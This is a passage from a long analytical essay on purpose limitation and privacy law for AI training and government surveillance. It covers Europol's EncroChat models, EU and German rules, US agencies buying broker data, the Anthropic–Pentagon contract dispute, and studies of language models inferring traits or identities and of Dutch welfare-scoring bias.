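Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), EU police forces can use data collected for one crime-fighting purpose for another only if a law authorises the new use and the use is necessary and proportionate. The directive has no compatibility test for such reuse. Using the data for something other than fighting crime also requires legal authority, and the GDPR normally applies.

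Necessity is probably the hardest condition for training to meet. If a force could build an equally good tool from artificial records, or from a tenth of the real ones, it doesn't need the full set of real records. The directive requires strict necessity for data on health, ethnicity or political opinions. It also requires forces to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses. A developer who combined all their records in one training set would lose that distinction.

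The directive doesn't mention training. A police force's general powers may cover it if it is part of fighting crime, but if training is a separate purpose, the force needs a law that allows it.

Two 2022 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice suggest that training a system is often a separate purpose from the one the data was collected for. In *Digi*, a Hungarian internet provider had copied customers' details into a test database after a server fault. The court treated testing as a further purpose, though one that could be compatible with the customers' contracts, since customers benefit from a service that works. It also held that the company couldn't keep the copy for longer than the tests required.

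*Case C‑180/21*, decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned a Bulgarian man whom prosecutors first recorded as a victim and later accused. The court held that investigating a crime and prosecuting someone are different purposes, so the prosecutors had to meet the directive's two conditions. If two stages of a single case have different purposes, it is hard to see how building a tool for future cases could be part of the original purpose.

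### Europol and the EncroChat messages

Europol, the EU's police agency, directly faced the question of whether training is a separate purpose. National forces send it large datasets, such as the contents of seized phones. Its rules allow it to process data only on certain groups of people, including suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses, but it had stored many datasets without working out whose data they contained. According to ITPro's *Europol ordered to delete huge cache of unlawfully stored data*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) admonished Europol in September 2020 and later ordered it to delete data on people with no established link to crime.

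BetaNews' *European watchdog orders Europol to delete 4 petabytes* (2022) reported that the data had accumulated over six years. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, defended Europol, arguing that police need the tools, resources and time to analyse data that other forces have lawfully sent them. That is a reasonable argument for spending a few months sorting the data, since nobody can know whose details are on a seized phone before looking, but it doesn't justify keeping everybody's data for years.

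Europol wanted to train models on messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that French and Dutch police had broken into in 2020. Computer Weekly reports that Europol planned seven models and had more than 60 million messages to examine. The agency had good reason to want help, since one analyst spending ten seconds on each message would need roughly a century of full-time work to read them all.

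In January 2021 Europol consulted the EDPS about a project of this kind. The EDPS replied that March in its *Opinion on a Prior Consultation Requested by Europol* (2022). The investigation's name is redacted in the published version, but the description fits EncroChat. Europol planned to take models that others had trained, including the general language model BERT, and train some of them further on case data labelled by its staff. The finished models would pick out the messages most worth reading.

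Europol argued that this training was not an "isolated and distinct processing operation" and so needed no policy of its own. The EDPS accepted that running the finished models was part of Europol's ordinary analysis, but it doubted that the same legal power covered training. It reasoned that an off-the-shelf program works once installed, whereas these models first needed further development on personal data.

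Europol had a stronger argument than most agencies would, because it meant to run the models on messages from the same investigation. Training of this kind resembles an analyst learning a gang's slang by reading its messages. The comparison fails if the agency keeps the model for its next investigation, because messages from one case then help it search the phones of people unconnected to that case. Europol also wanted to keep its labelled training data as an important resource for improving the algorithm, which suggests that it was considering further uses.

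The EDPS also found practical problems. Europol hadn't explained whether it would retrain the models, or what it would do if some of the training data were wrong. It cited 99.8% accuracy for a face-matching model on a standard set of photographs, but didn't say whether this held for different ethnic groups and ages. Europol's database couldn't yet provide a proper record of who had looked at what. The EDPS thought the planned human checks looked meaningful, but concluded that it had too little information to say whether the project was lawful.

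In June 2021, Europol adopted its policy *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools*. That September, ten EDPS inspectors visited its headquarters to examine the EncroChat project.

Under a 2022 change to EU law, Europol may use personal data in research projects that include training and testing algorithms. It must describe each project beforehand and inform the EDPS, keep the data in a separate environment, and delete them when the project ends. It may not use this processing to take measures against the people in the data. The amended law treats training as a separate purpose and permits it, but its safeguards mostly protect the people whose data Europol trains on, not the people it will later examine with the finished tool.

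The same amendments let Europol keep processing some of the old datasets. Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing* reports that the EDPS asked the court to annul those provisions in September 2022. A year later the EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible, without deciding whether the provisions were lawful. Lawmakers can therefore undo much of the effect of a regulator's deletion order before the agency has finished deleting the data.

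### German police laws

Several German states, including Hamburg, Baden-Württemberg and Berlin, have also passed laws that specifically allow police to train AI on personal data. Hamburg's law lets police use data they already hold lawfully if the tool needs unaltered data, or if anonymising the data would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Disproportionate effort is a weak limit because anonymising free-text police reports always takes a lot of work, so a force could nearly always claim that the effort was disproportionate.

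Laws in Hesse and Hamburg had allowed a related practice by letting police link their databases and analyse them automatically, which Hesse did with Palantir software. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own.

The court reasoned that linking stored records intrudes on a person's rights again after the original collection, because it can reveal new things about them. The severity of the intrusion depends on the kinds of data and the methods. If a law limits neither, police may use such analysis only against a sufficiently specific danger to something especially important, such as someone's life. The court was particularly wary of self-learning systems, because officers may be unable to trace how such a system reached a result. It also noted that police files include many people who have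 done nothing wrong, such as witnesses.

That ruling was about operating a system, and supporters of the training laws can argue that training is less intrusive. Training adjusts a model's weights and usually reveals nothing new about a particular witness. This argument is good for ordinary incident reports, provided the police don't let the developers browse them.

The argument is much weaker for recordings from phone taps and other covert surveillance. There, the court asks whether police could lawfully have collected the same data for the new purpose by similar means. No judge would let police tap a phone just to get examples of how people talk. A law that allowed training on phone taps would therefore seem hard to defend, unless the court decided that training is so harmless that the test shouldn't apply.

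### Data with "low or no" privacy

British intelligence agencies hold "bulk personal datasets", which contain data about many people, most of them of no interest to the agencies. An agency normally needs a warrant from a minister, with a judge's approval, to keep and examine one. The agencies complained that this made little sense for material anyone could download. David Anderson, the lawyer who wrote the 2023 review of Britain's surveillance law, agreed. One of his main reasons was that companies and universities could freely train models on public datasets while the agencies had to wait for a warrant.

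The 2024 Act created a lighter regime for datasets in which people could have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". The agency has to consider all the circumstances, and in particular:

- the nature of the data;
- how far the people concerned made the data public or agreed to their publication;
- whether someone published them under editorial control or professional standards;
- how widely known they are;
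- how far they have already been used in public.

A judge can approve a whole category of such datasets for a year. The agency can then add datasets that fit the category without returning to the judge for each one.

This seems sensible for a newspaper archive or an online encyclopaedia. An agency that wants a model to translate Russian needs a large amount of Russian text, and requiring a warrant for each archive would protect hardly anyone. But civil liberties groups warned that the same words could cover public social media posts or footage from public cameras. The agencies also make the first judgement about their own data.

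A deeper objection is that the test depends mainly on how private the data are, not on what the agency will do with them. Training a translation model on a million public posts does little to the people who wrote them, but training a model on the same posts to guess which writers are likely to join a protest could affect them much more. As the Investigatory Powers Commissioner observed, a model's purpose could count against using the lighter rules, and Parliament could have written that into the test.

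The regime covers only the intelligence agencies, but British police also plan to reuse more of their data. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that tools under development with Palantir will let investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has banned some systems outright since February 2025. Four of its bans matter most for monitoring.

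The first covers systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. It doesn't cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. It also doesn't cover predictions about places, or about companies with suspicious transactions.

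If a European agency built a copy of MARA to predict bribery, the ban might well apply, because party membership in September is not a fact linked to any crime. But the ban covers only criminal offences, and MARA's training label was dismissal. An agency could describe its system as predicting disciplinary problems, use the same features and produce much the same list of names.

Another ban covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines such systems by their use of biometric data, so an employer may not use software that infers a police officer's anger from the sound of her voice, but the ban doesn't cover software that rates the words in a transcript.

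The ban on social scoring comes closest to purpose limitation. It applies when an organisation evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads someone to treat them badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It also applies when the bad treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A city that used library fines to decide whom to inspect for benefit fraud could easily break this rule.

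The Act bans systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage. This restricts collection, but the European Commission's guidelines exclude databases that developers use only to train or test models without identifying anyone.

The other three bans apply to selling a system, putting it into service or using it. A laboratory could train a banned crime-prediction system on people's profiles without breaking the AI Act, so long as nobody sold or used it. The GDPR would still apply. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

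The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools, do cover training data. Developers must check that their data are representative, look for biases, and take account of where personal data came from and why they were originally collected. A developer that trained a crime model on fare records would at least have to write that down, though the Act doesn't say which purposes are acceptable.

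The EU has now delayed those rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. Parliament approved the part on the AI Act in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes, which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk requirements but kept the Act's main provisions, and added restrictions on apps that create fake nude pictures of real people.

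Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that Brussels has only gained time. That may be a fair complaint for a company trying to comply, but the delay matters to people the police score in the meantime, because nobody yet has to check the training data under those rules.

### A new legal ground for AI training

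The other half of the Omnibus would change the GDPR, but it isn't law yet. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that member states opposed a new article allowing AI training on the ground of "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. But on 21 October the Council adopted a negotiating position that includes such an article. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides have to negotiate.

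KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that under the Council's text, organisations could rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, but would still have to weigh it against the interests of the people concerned, who could object. Special category data could be in a training set only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, stop them from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties.

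In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the plan "digital expropriation". His organisation argues that the text assumes companies' interests prevail, even for chats and posts that people wrote decades ago. I think this goes somewhat too far if the interests on each side must still be weighed, as KIberblick reads the text. But a right to object does little for people who don't know that a company has their data. Both sides' arguments also have a gap, because a legal ground doesn't normally remove the need for a compatible purpose. Much would depend on whether courts took the new article to settle both the legal ground and the compatibility of purpose.

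Police and other public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their official tasks, so the change would mainly help the companies that sell them software. A company could train a fraud detector on its customers' data and then license the model to a ministry.

The Council's rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, could matter just as much. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them. A developer might claim that it can't identify anyone from location trails without names, although four points are often enough to single somebody out. The rule's effect would therefore depend largely on how strictly regulators judged a recipient's ability to identify people.

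### Limiting the model as well as the data

A model trained for one purpose can be used for another even if its training data are never shared. Suppose a hospital, with its patients' consent, uses recordings of their speech to train a model to detect depression. It then deletes the recordings and sells the model to an employer, who uses it on job applicants. The hospital has done this without giving the employer any patient data or collecting any from the applicants.

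In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier proposed closing this gap by applying purpose limitation to models too. Whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose beforehand and could use it only for that purpose. The limit would also bind anyone who later received the model. They argue that ordinary data protection comes too late, because a company that owns a trained model can make predictions about people who were never in the training data. Anonymising the training data doesn't protect those people either.

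For monitoring systems, the proposal would fill the gap in Europol's research rules. If Europol had trained a model to sort EncroChat messages, it would need new authority before using the model on a protest group's messages. The people being monitored would have some protection whether or not their own data had been used for training.

It is hard to say how broad a purpose may be. Google's researchers trained BERT on books and Wikipedia to process language in general, and Europol proposed to adapt it for sorting criminals' messages. If "processing language" is an acceptable purpose, a purpose limit would have allowed both uses. If it is too broad, nobody could publish a general model for hospitals, translators and police to adapt. The limit would be more workable if it applied from the point when somebody adapts a general model for a particular task, since by then they know what they want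 it to do.

Another objection is that public data gets its value from reuse. In the Omnibus negotiations, a text from the Council of the EU treats the availability of data as a precondition for competitive digital businesses. A better argument is that reuse lets outsiders scrutinize agencies. Researchers used New York's stop-and-frisk records to look for racial bias, though the police didn't collect them for that purpose. A strict rule against reuse would let an agency block such scrutiny by defining the purpose of its records narrowly, and corrupt agencies would have the most reason to do so.

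Purpose limitation can allow training on records that a government publishes so that people can check its work, because scrutiny is one of their purposes. Ukraine publishes its tenders partly so that outsiders can look for rigged ones, so the monitoring project Dozorro could state its purpose in a sentence and keep to it. Records that an agency never meant to publish, such as police stop records, would need a law that adds scrutiny to their purposes.

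## May a government buy data it could not demand?

An agency may be able to buy personal data even when it can't reuse the records it holds and has no grounds for a court order to get more. This is a particular problem in the United States, which has no comprehensive privacy law for companies. American agencies call what they buy "commercially available information". It can include location trails, browsing histories and financial records, and an agency can use it to investigate one person or to train a model.

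### From an app to an agency

Suppose a woman opens a free weather app that she has allowed to use her location. Like many apps, it contains a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code from another company for something like maps or advertising. The SDK may send that company her location and her phone's advertising identifier.

Her location can also leak through an advertising auction. When the app has room for an advert, it sends out a request for bids, which may include the identifier, the name of the app and her location. An exchange passes the request to many bidders. Those who lose the auction have still seen the request, so a company can take part just to collect data. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a report by a European think tank, notes that intelligence agencies could do this themselves through shell companies, because registering is fairly easy.

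After joining these records into a trail, a broker can sell it to an agency or to a company that makes search tools. Techdirt's *Docs Expose CBP’s Use Of Ad Data To Track People’s Movements* (2026) explains that investigators can use such a tool to run a geofence search themselves.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tested advertising data between 2019 and 2021. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) revealed an internal document about the purchases and reported that such data often comes from video games, dating services and fitness trackers. Interface reports that CBP acquired personal information directly from a broker and through two commercial platforms, and that the location data came from both software development kits (SDKs) and auctions.

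Techdirt suspects that CBP is still buying location data, although the agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2023 that it would stop. A document about a pilot that ended in 2021 can't confirm whether it did. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is also part of the Department of Homeland Security, has more recently bought tools that can monitor the phones in a whole neighbourhood. ICE agreed to brief Wyden's office about the purchase in February 2026, but cancelled the briefing the day before. In 2023, the department's inspector general found that several of its agencies, including ICE, had broken federal law when they bought phone location data. The inspector general also reported that a CBP employee had used such data to track colleagues.

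European agencies buy this data too. Since 2022, at least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc, which searches advertising data for locations. Interface asked intelligence watchdogs from eleven democracies how much they could see of such deals. All but one delegation said that nobody informed them of new contracts, and none could block or delay one. These answers mostly describe the watchdogs' legal position, which others can check, though a watchdog that wants more powers has some reason to stress what it lacks. Norway's watchdog concluded that the intelligence service was buying metadata unlawfully, and the defence ministry responded by applying its rules for openly available information to the purchases.

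This data also covers officials. German journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a broker, enough to build movement profiles of tens of thousands of security and military staff. An agency that pays brokers therefore helps fund a market that exposes its own employees.

### The gap in the warrant rule

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's two rulings on phone locations, both concerned records that police had compelled a company to hand over. Federal agencies argue that neither ruling applies when they buy data, because nobody is compelled to sell it. A 1986 law generally stops phone and internet companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, but it lets them pass many records to other businesses, which can then sell them to the government.

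Detectives have to persuade a judge before they can get Google's records of where one robbery suspect spent an afternoon, yet an agency with a large enough budget can buy months of location data on millions of people it doesn't suspect of anything.

The agencies defend their purchases by saying they are ordinary customers. The *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, describes the agencies as lawful buyers in a market that also serves companies and foreign adversaries, and says the data often has critical intelligence value. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators in March 2026 that the bureau's purchases had produced valuable intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI* (2026). The bureau later pointed out that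 he hadn't said it was buying Americans' locations. Senator Tom Cotton argued that if anyone else can buy data that would help find a child molester, the FBI should buy it too. He compared the data to rubbish left on the kerb, which the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 police could search.

Cotton has a point about the market. EPIC's *Closing the Front Door* (2026) reports that 33 brokers told California they had sold data to, or shared it with, entities tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would be strange if a foreign spy could look up a fugitive's movements and the police could not. But ODNI's definition of commercially available information also includes data that companies supply exclusively to the government, so it isn't always true that anyone can buy it. The comparison with rubbish is also weak, because people know when they have put the bins out, but hardly anyone knows that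 a weather app has sent their location to an auction.

Jake Laperruque, a critic of these purchases at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that buying the data is like paying a landlord for the key to a tenant's flat. Another critic, Patrick Eddington of the libertarian Cato Institute, observed that a car rental company can't send armed agents to break down someone's door. Eddington's argument seems stronger, because it explains why a constitution might forbid the government to buy what a business may buy. Tokson (2023) argues in *When the Government Buys Sensitive Personal Data* that police purchases of sensitive data probably violate the Fourth Amendment, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

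Outsiders can't easily test how useful the purchases are, because agencies disclose so little about them. Even if they are very useful, that doesn't explain why agencies couldn't get a warrant instead. In 2023 the FBI's previous director said that the bureau had bought location data from advertising for an earlier pilot, and had since used a court-authorised process to get it. Investigators who have a suspect can evidently get the data without buying it.

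Training is different because an agency could hardly get a warrant for millions of identifiable data trails, so buying them may be its only practical option. Interface lists training AI models among the uses of purchased data, citing the 2023 review of Britain's surveillance law, which noted that the best training data are sometimes commercially curated.

### The intelligence agencies' own rules

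ODNI first issued its framework in May 2024, and has since replaced it with a revised version. Purchased data count as "sensitive" if the agency knows or reasonably expects that they contain either of the following:

- a substantial volume of information that can identify Americans;
- more than a trivial volume of data on matters such as their health, finances, religion or politics, or on activities that reveal a pattern of life, allow predictions of future acts or show how people exercise their rights.

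Before acquiring sensitive data, an agency must identify why it needs the data and what legal authority it has, look into where the data came from, consider whether a masked or filtered version would still meet the need, and weigh the data's value against the risks to privacy and security. The head of the agency or a senior delegate must approve the acquisition. The agency must then consider extra safeguards, such as requiring senior approval for any search likely to return information about many Americans.

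Faiza Patel, of the Brennan Center for Justice, criticises the framework in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* for leaving too much to the agencies, which decide what counts as a "substantial volume" and which safeguards they need. She also objects that it doesn't list location tracking as sensitive. This second criticism is slightly unfair, since an appendix treats a phone's long-term location record as identifying information if other data could reveal the owner. But the appendix doesn't mention short records, which the Supreme Court protected in *Chatrie*.

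An exemption for research and development matters more for training. An agency can skip the framework's requirements for sensitive data if it notifies ODNI beforehand, has an ethics board or similar body oversee the work, and uses the data for nothing else. Building a model could well qualify. The exemption restricts later use of the data but doesn't mention the model, so an agency could argue that it may train on the trails and then run the model on other people.

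FedScoop reported in March 2026 that it was unclear whether the framework still applied. It evidently does for at least some agencies, because the U.S. Space Force (2026) tells units in its guidance to follow it. ODNI also published its first public report on the purchases in September 2026, with figures on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and some of what they spend. But the framework binds only intelligence agencies. Sherman (2026) points out in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that the report has widened the transparency gap between them and the other federal agencies that buy data. CBP and ICE, whose purchases caused much of the recent controversy, aren't on the framework's distribution list.

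### Bills and state laws

In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a stricter rule, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, by 219 votes to 199. It would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up.

Supporters tried again during the 2026 debate over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, including their messages with Americans, without individual warrants. Congress had set the power to expire that April. EPIC, a privacy group, urged lawmakers to close the data broker loophole before renewing it. In March, members of both parties in both chambers introduced a new version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require a warrant to buy Americans' data. The bill was still pending in July.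 In August, Common Dreams reported that campaigners were again asking Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, so the renewal debate had not produced a ban.

Montana was the first state to act. Its Senate Bill 282, in force since October 2025, bars state and local agencies from buying data such as precise locations and private communications without a warrant or another form of court approval, but Montana can't impose that rule on the FBI. California regulates the sellers instead, letting residents send a single request for every registered broker to delete their data. That could do more to limit federal purchases, since brokers can't sell data they have deleted, but it protects only people who make the request.

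A ban on buying data would apply at an earlier stage than a ban on training or operating a model. An agency that never gets the data can neither train a model on them nor search them. But companies also sell finished analysis. Interface describes arrangements in which the data stay on the company's servers and the agency receives only the results. A law that banned only the purchase of location records could therefore leave an agency free to buy a risk score computed from them.

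### What language models change

Agencies were combining purchased datasets long before language models. Older tools mostly linked records through a shared detail, such as a name or phone number, and analysts had to sort the material into categories first. Faiza Patel argues in Just Security that language models remove both limits. They can process unsorted reports, transcripts and posts, and they can identify people from the content and style of their writing. In recent studies, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some participants in interviews that researchers had redacted.

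The cost of surveillance also used to protect people. Justice Samuel Alito observed in a 2012 case about GPS tracking that the greatest protections of privacy had once been practical. Suppose an analyst needs a full day to turn one person's purchased records into a profile. Profiling a town of 50,000 people would take more than 200 analysts working for a year. If a model could do the same work for a dollar a person, profiling the town would cost $50,000.

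An analyst can also start with a trait and ask for everyone who has it. Patel's examples include asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE, or to organise an anti-abortion rally. Some purchased data would be well suited to such searches. In 2020 *Motherboard* reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

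Patel warns that the answers may be wrong, and that an analyst who fears missing a threat may act on them anyway. Part of her evidence concerns a model from 2023, and today's models are considerably more reliable. That helps people whom an older model would have misidentified, but it is worse for the actual protesters, whom a better model is more likely to find.

The agency can use a general model to answer questions about purchased records without training it on them, so a limit on buying or searching the data matters more here than a limit on training.

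### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The most prominent dispute over such searches has been between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over contract terms. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's language model, Claude, on its classified networks under terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" and moved to exclude it from defence contracts.

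The Pentagon's disagreement with Anthropic over surveillance may have been largely about purchased data, which "any lawful use" would include. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the law and the department's own policies already barred mass surveillance of Americans, so no further restriction was necessary. But according to Just Security, the Pentagon doesn't count its purchases from brokers as mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of people's movements, browsing and associations, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. According to EPIC, *The New York Times* reported that the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans.

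*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Michael also objected in principle to letting a private company set the military's rules. This objection is serious because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company with worse judgement could use the same power to block operations that most citizens support.

Under OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, the company's systems shall not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". These terms are stricter on purchased data than any federal statute. But the word "intentionally" could allow a search of foreigners' data that also returned data on many Americans, and the Pentagon could argue that a particular analysis wasn't surveillance.

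Anthropic sued over the designation, with mixed results so far. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, ruling on one of two parallel designations, found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The judge did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*).

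On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted the Pentagon's concern that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. That concern is much more convincing for a model that helps direct a battle than for one that reads purchased browsing histories. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was meant for suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

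Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). By then, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Neither ruling decided whether the Pentagon may buy Americans' data or search that data with AI.

### Can a contract do the work of a law?

A contract can help while Congress does nothing. A supplier can refuse a use that no statute forbids, and employees on both sides can cite a written term if they see a breach.

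However, the people in the data are not parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it. They may never learn of a breach, and the supplier may not either, because it may see little of what happens on a classified network. The government and the supplier can also change the terms without telling the public.

Even a supplier that discovered a breach might struggle to act on it. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling or degrading a model that the armed forces depend on. An agency can also go elsewhere. By May the Pentagon had deals with eight other companies, and it could run a freely downloadable model on its own machines without any supplier's permission.

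Michael's objection that one company shouldn't write the military's rules is therefore a good argument for Congress to write them. A statute could bind the Pentagon, the FBI and CBP, whichever model they used, and courts could enforce it. It could also let an agency buy a map publisher's data without a warrant but require one for data on a named person's movements. A company selling a general-purpose model is badly placed to enforce that distinction.

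## Does leaving data out of training protect anyone?

Even if a law barred developers from training monitoring systems on records of people's religion, a model could still treat members of one religion differently if a permitted record, such as their travel, correlated with membership. Such a record is called a proxy, and a model can rely on one even if its developer has never heard of the group.

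Say a tenth of a city's residents belong to a religious group. Every week 70% of the members visit a certain district, perhaps because their place of worship is there, and so do 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 residents, that makes 70 members and 45 others, so the chance that a visitor is a member is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 61%

Nobody recorded anyone's religion to get this figure. A second proxy of the same strength, such as shopping at a particular grocer, would raise the chance to about 96% for people with both habits, if the habits are unrelated within each group. Real habits overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower, but an agency with phone, payment and browsing records has far more than two proxies to combine.

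If investigators used to search members more often than other people, the labels will link the group to wrongdoing, and training will give visits to the district a positive weight, even if the model never infers who is a member. That weight also raises the scores of the 45 visitors who aren't members and may only work there.

Removing the district from the data would stop this, but the developer would first have to realise that it was a proxy. It would also hide a corrupt permit office in the same district. EU law helps somewhat, because the Court of Justice treats information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait, such as the name of an official's partner, as special category data. But nearly every record is a proxy for something, so a developer who applied that reasoning strictly would have little left to train on.

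### What likes and ordinary posts reveal

In an early study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) trained models to infer personal traits from Facebook likes. They used data from more than 58,000 volunteers who had also described themselves and taken psychological tests. Given one gay and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. The figure was 95% for a Black and a white American, and 85% for a Democrat and a Republican. Telling such pairs apart is easier than finding the gay men in a whole population, where even a small error rate among straight men would produce many false matches.

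Traces predict personality less well. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between social media traces and five personality traits. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people, so an agency that screened officials for a "dishonest personality" this way would misjudge many of them.

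Kosinski and his colleagues needed thousands of volunteers with known traits to train their models, and a ban on training with such data would have stopped them. Language models have largely removed the need for it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave general-purpose models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including income and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. The model placed one person in Melbourne because they had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, a manoeuvre drivers often make there. Commercial anonymising tools didn't prevent such guesses, because they left slang and local references in the text.

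Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether a model could infer people's politics when they were discussing something else. They chose about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, their comments on other subjects. When the model was given a user's comments from one forum at a time, it scored 0.61 on a measure of accuracy where guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user, the score rose to 0.80. These users were committed partisans, so people with milder views would be harder to classify, though newer models would probably do better with both groups.

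Most of a person's posts may contribute nothing to a guess about their age or sex. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that traces each inference to the posts behind it. The tool inferred the age and sex of 208 Reddit users with 84.6% accuracy, typically citing about 3% of a user's posts. A simpler method that didn't trace its evidence reached 92.1%. Deleting the cited posts reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. Such a tool could help people choose which posts to delete, but the posts that reveal someone's age may not be the ones that reveal their income, and deleting posts doesn't remove copies that an agency has already made.

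Language models can also work out who wrote something. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. AI agents with web search named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers note that people who publish their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Still, a ministry could afford to try this on every anonymous account that criticised it. If about one name in ten were wrong, some of its staff would come under suspicion for posts that other people had written.

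### Two Dutch welfare systems

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and found that it used 315 variables, including age, gender and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 concerned language. Lighthouse made two copies of the training data, changed the records so that everyone in one copy had poor Dutch and everyone in the other had good Dutch, and ran both through the model. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often when they had poor Dutch.

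Rotterdam changed the model's variables four times before it stopped using the model, and later accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. Lighthouse couldn't tell whether higher-scoring groups broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations on privacy grounds.

The Rotterdam data also show that people gain little from being left out of a training set. People under 27 made up about 7% of welfare recipients but only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people where a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the scores more than any other variable, and being young raised them.

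Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications. It used only 15 variables, which covered housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can be proxies for ethnicity. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), they cut some variables after a council representing benefit recipients objected, but the council still wanted the city to abandon the project.

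The first version, trained on 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more, and they did the opposite among applicants whose cases had not. In tests, this removed most of the difference.

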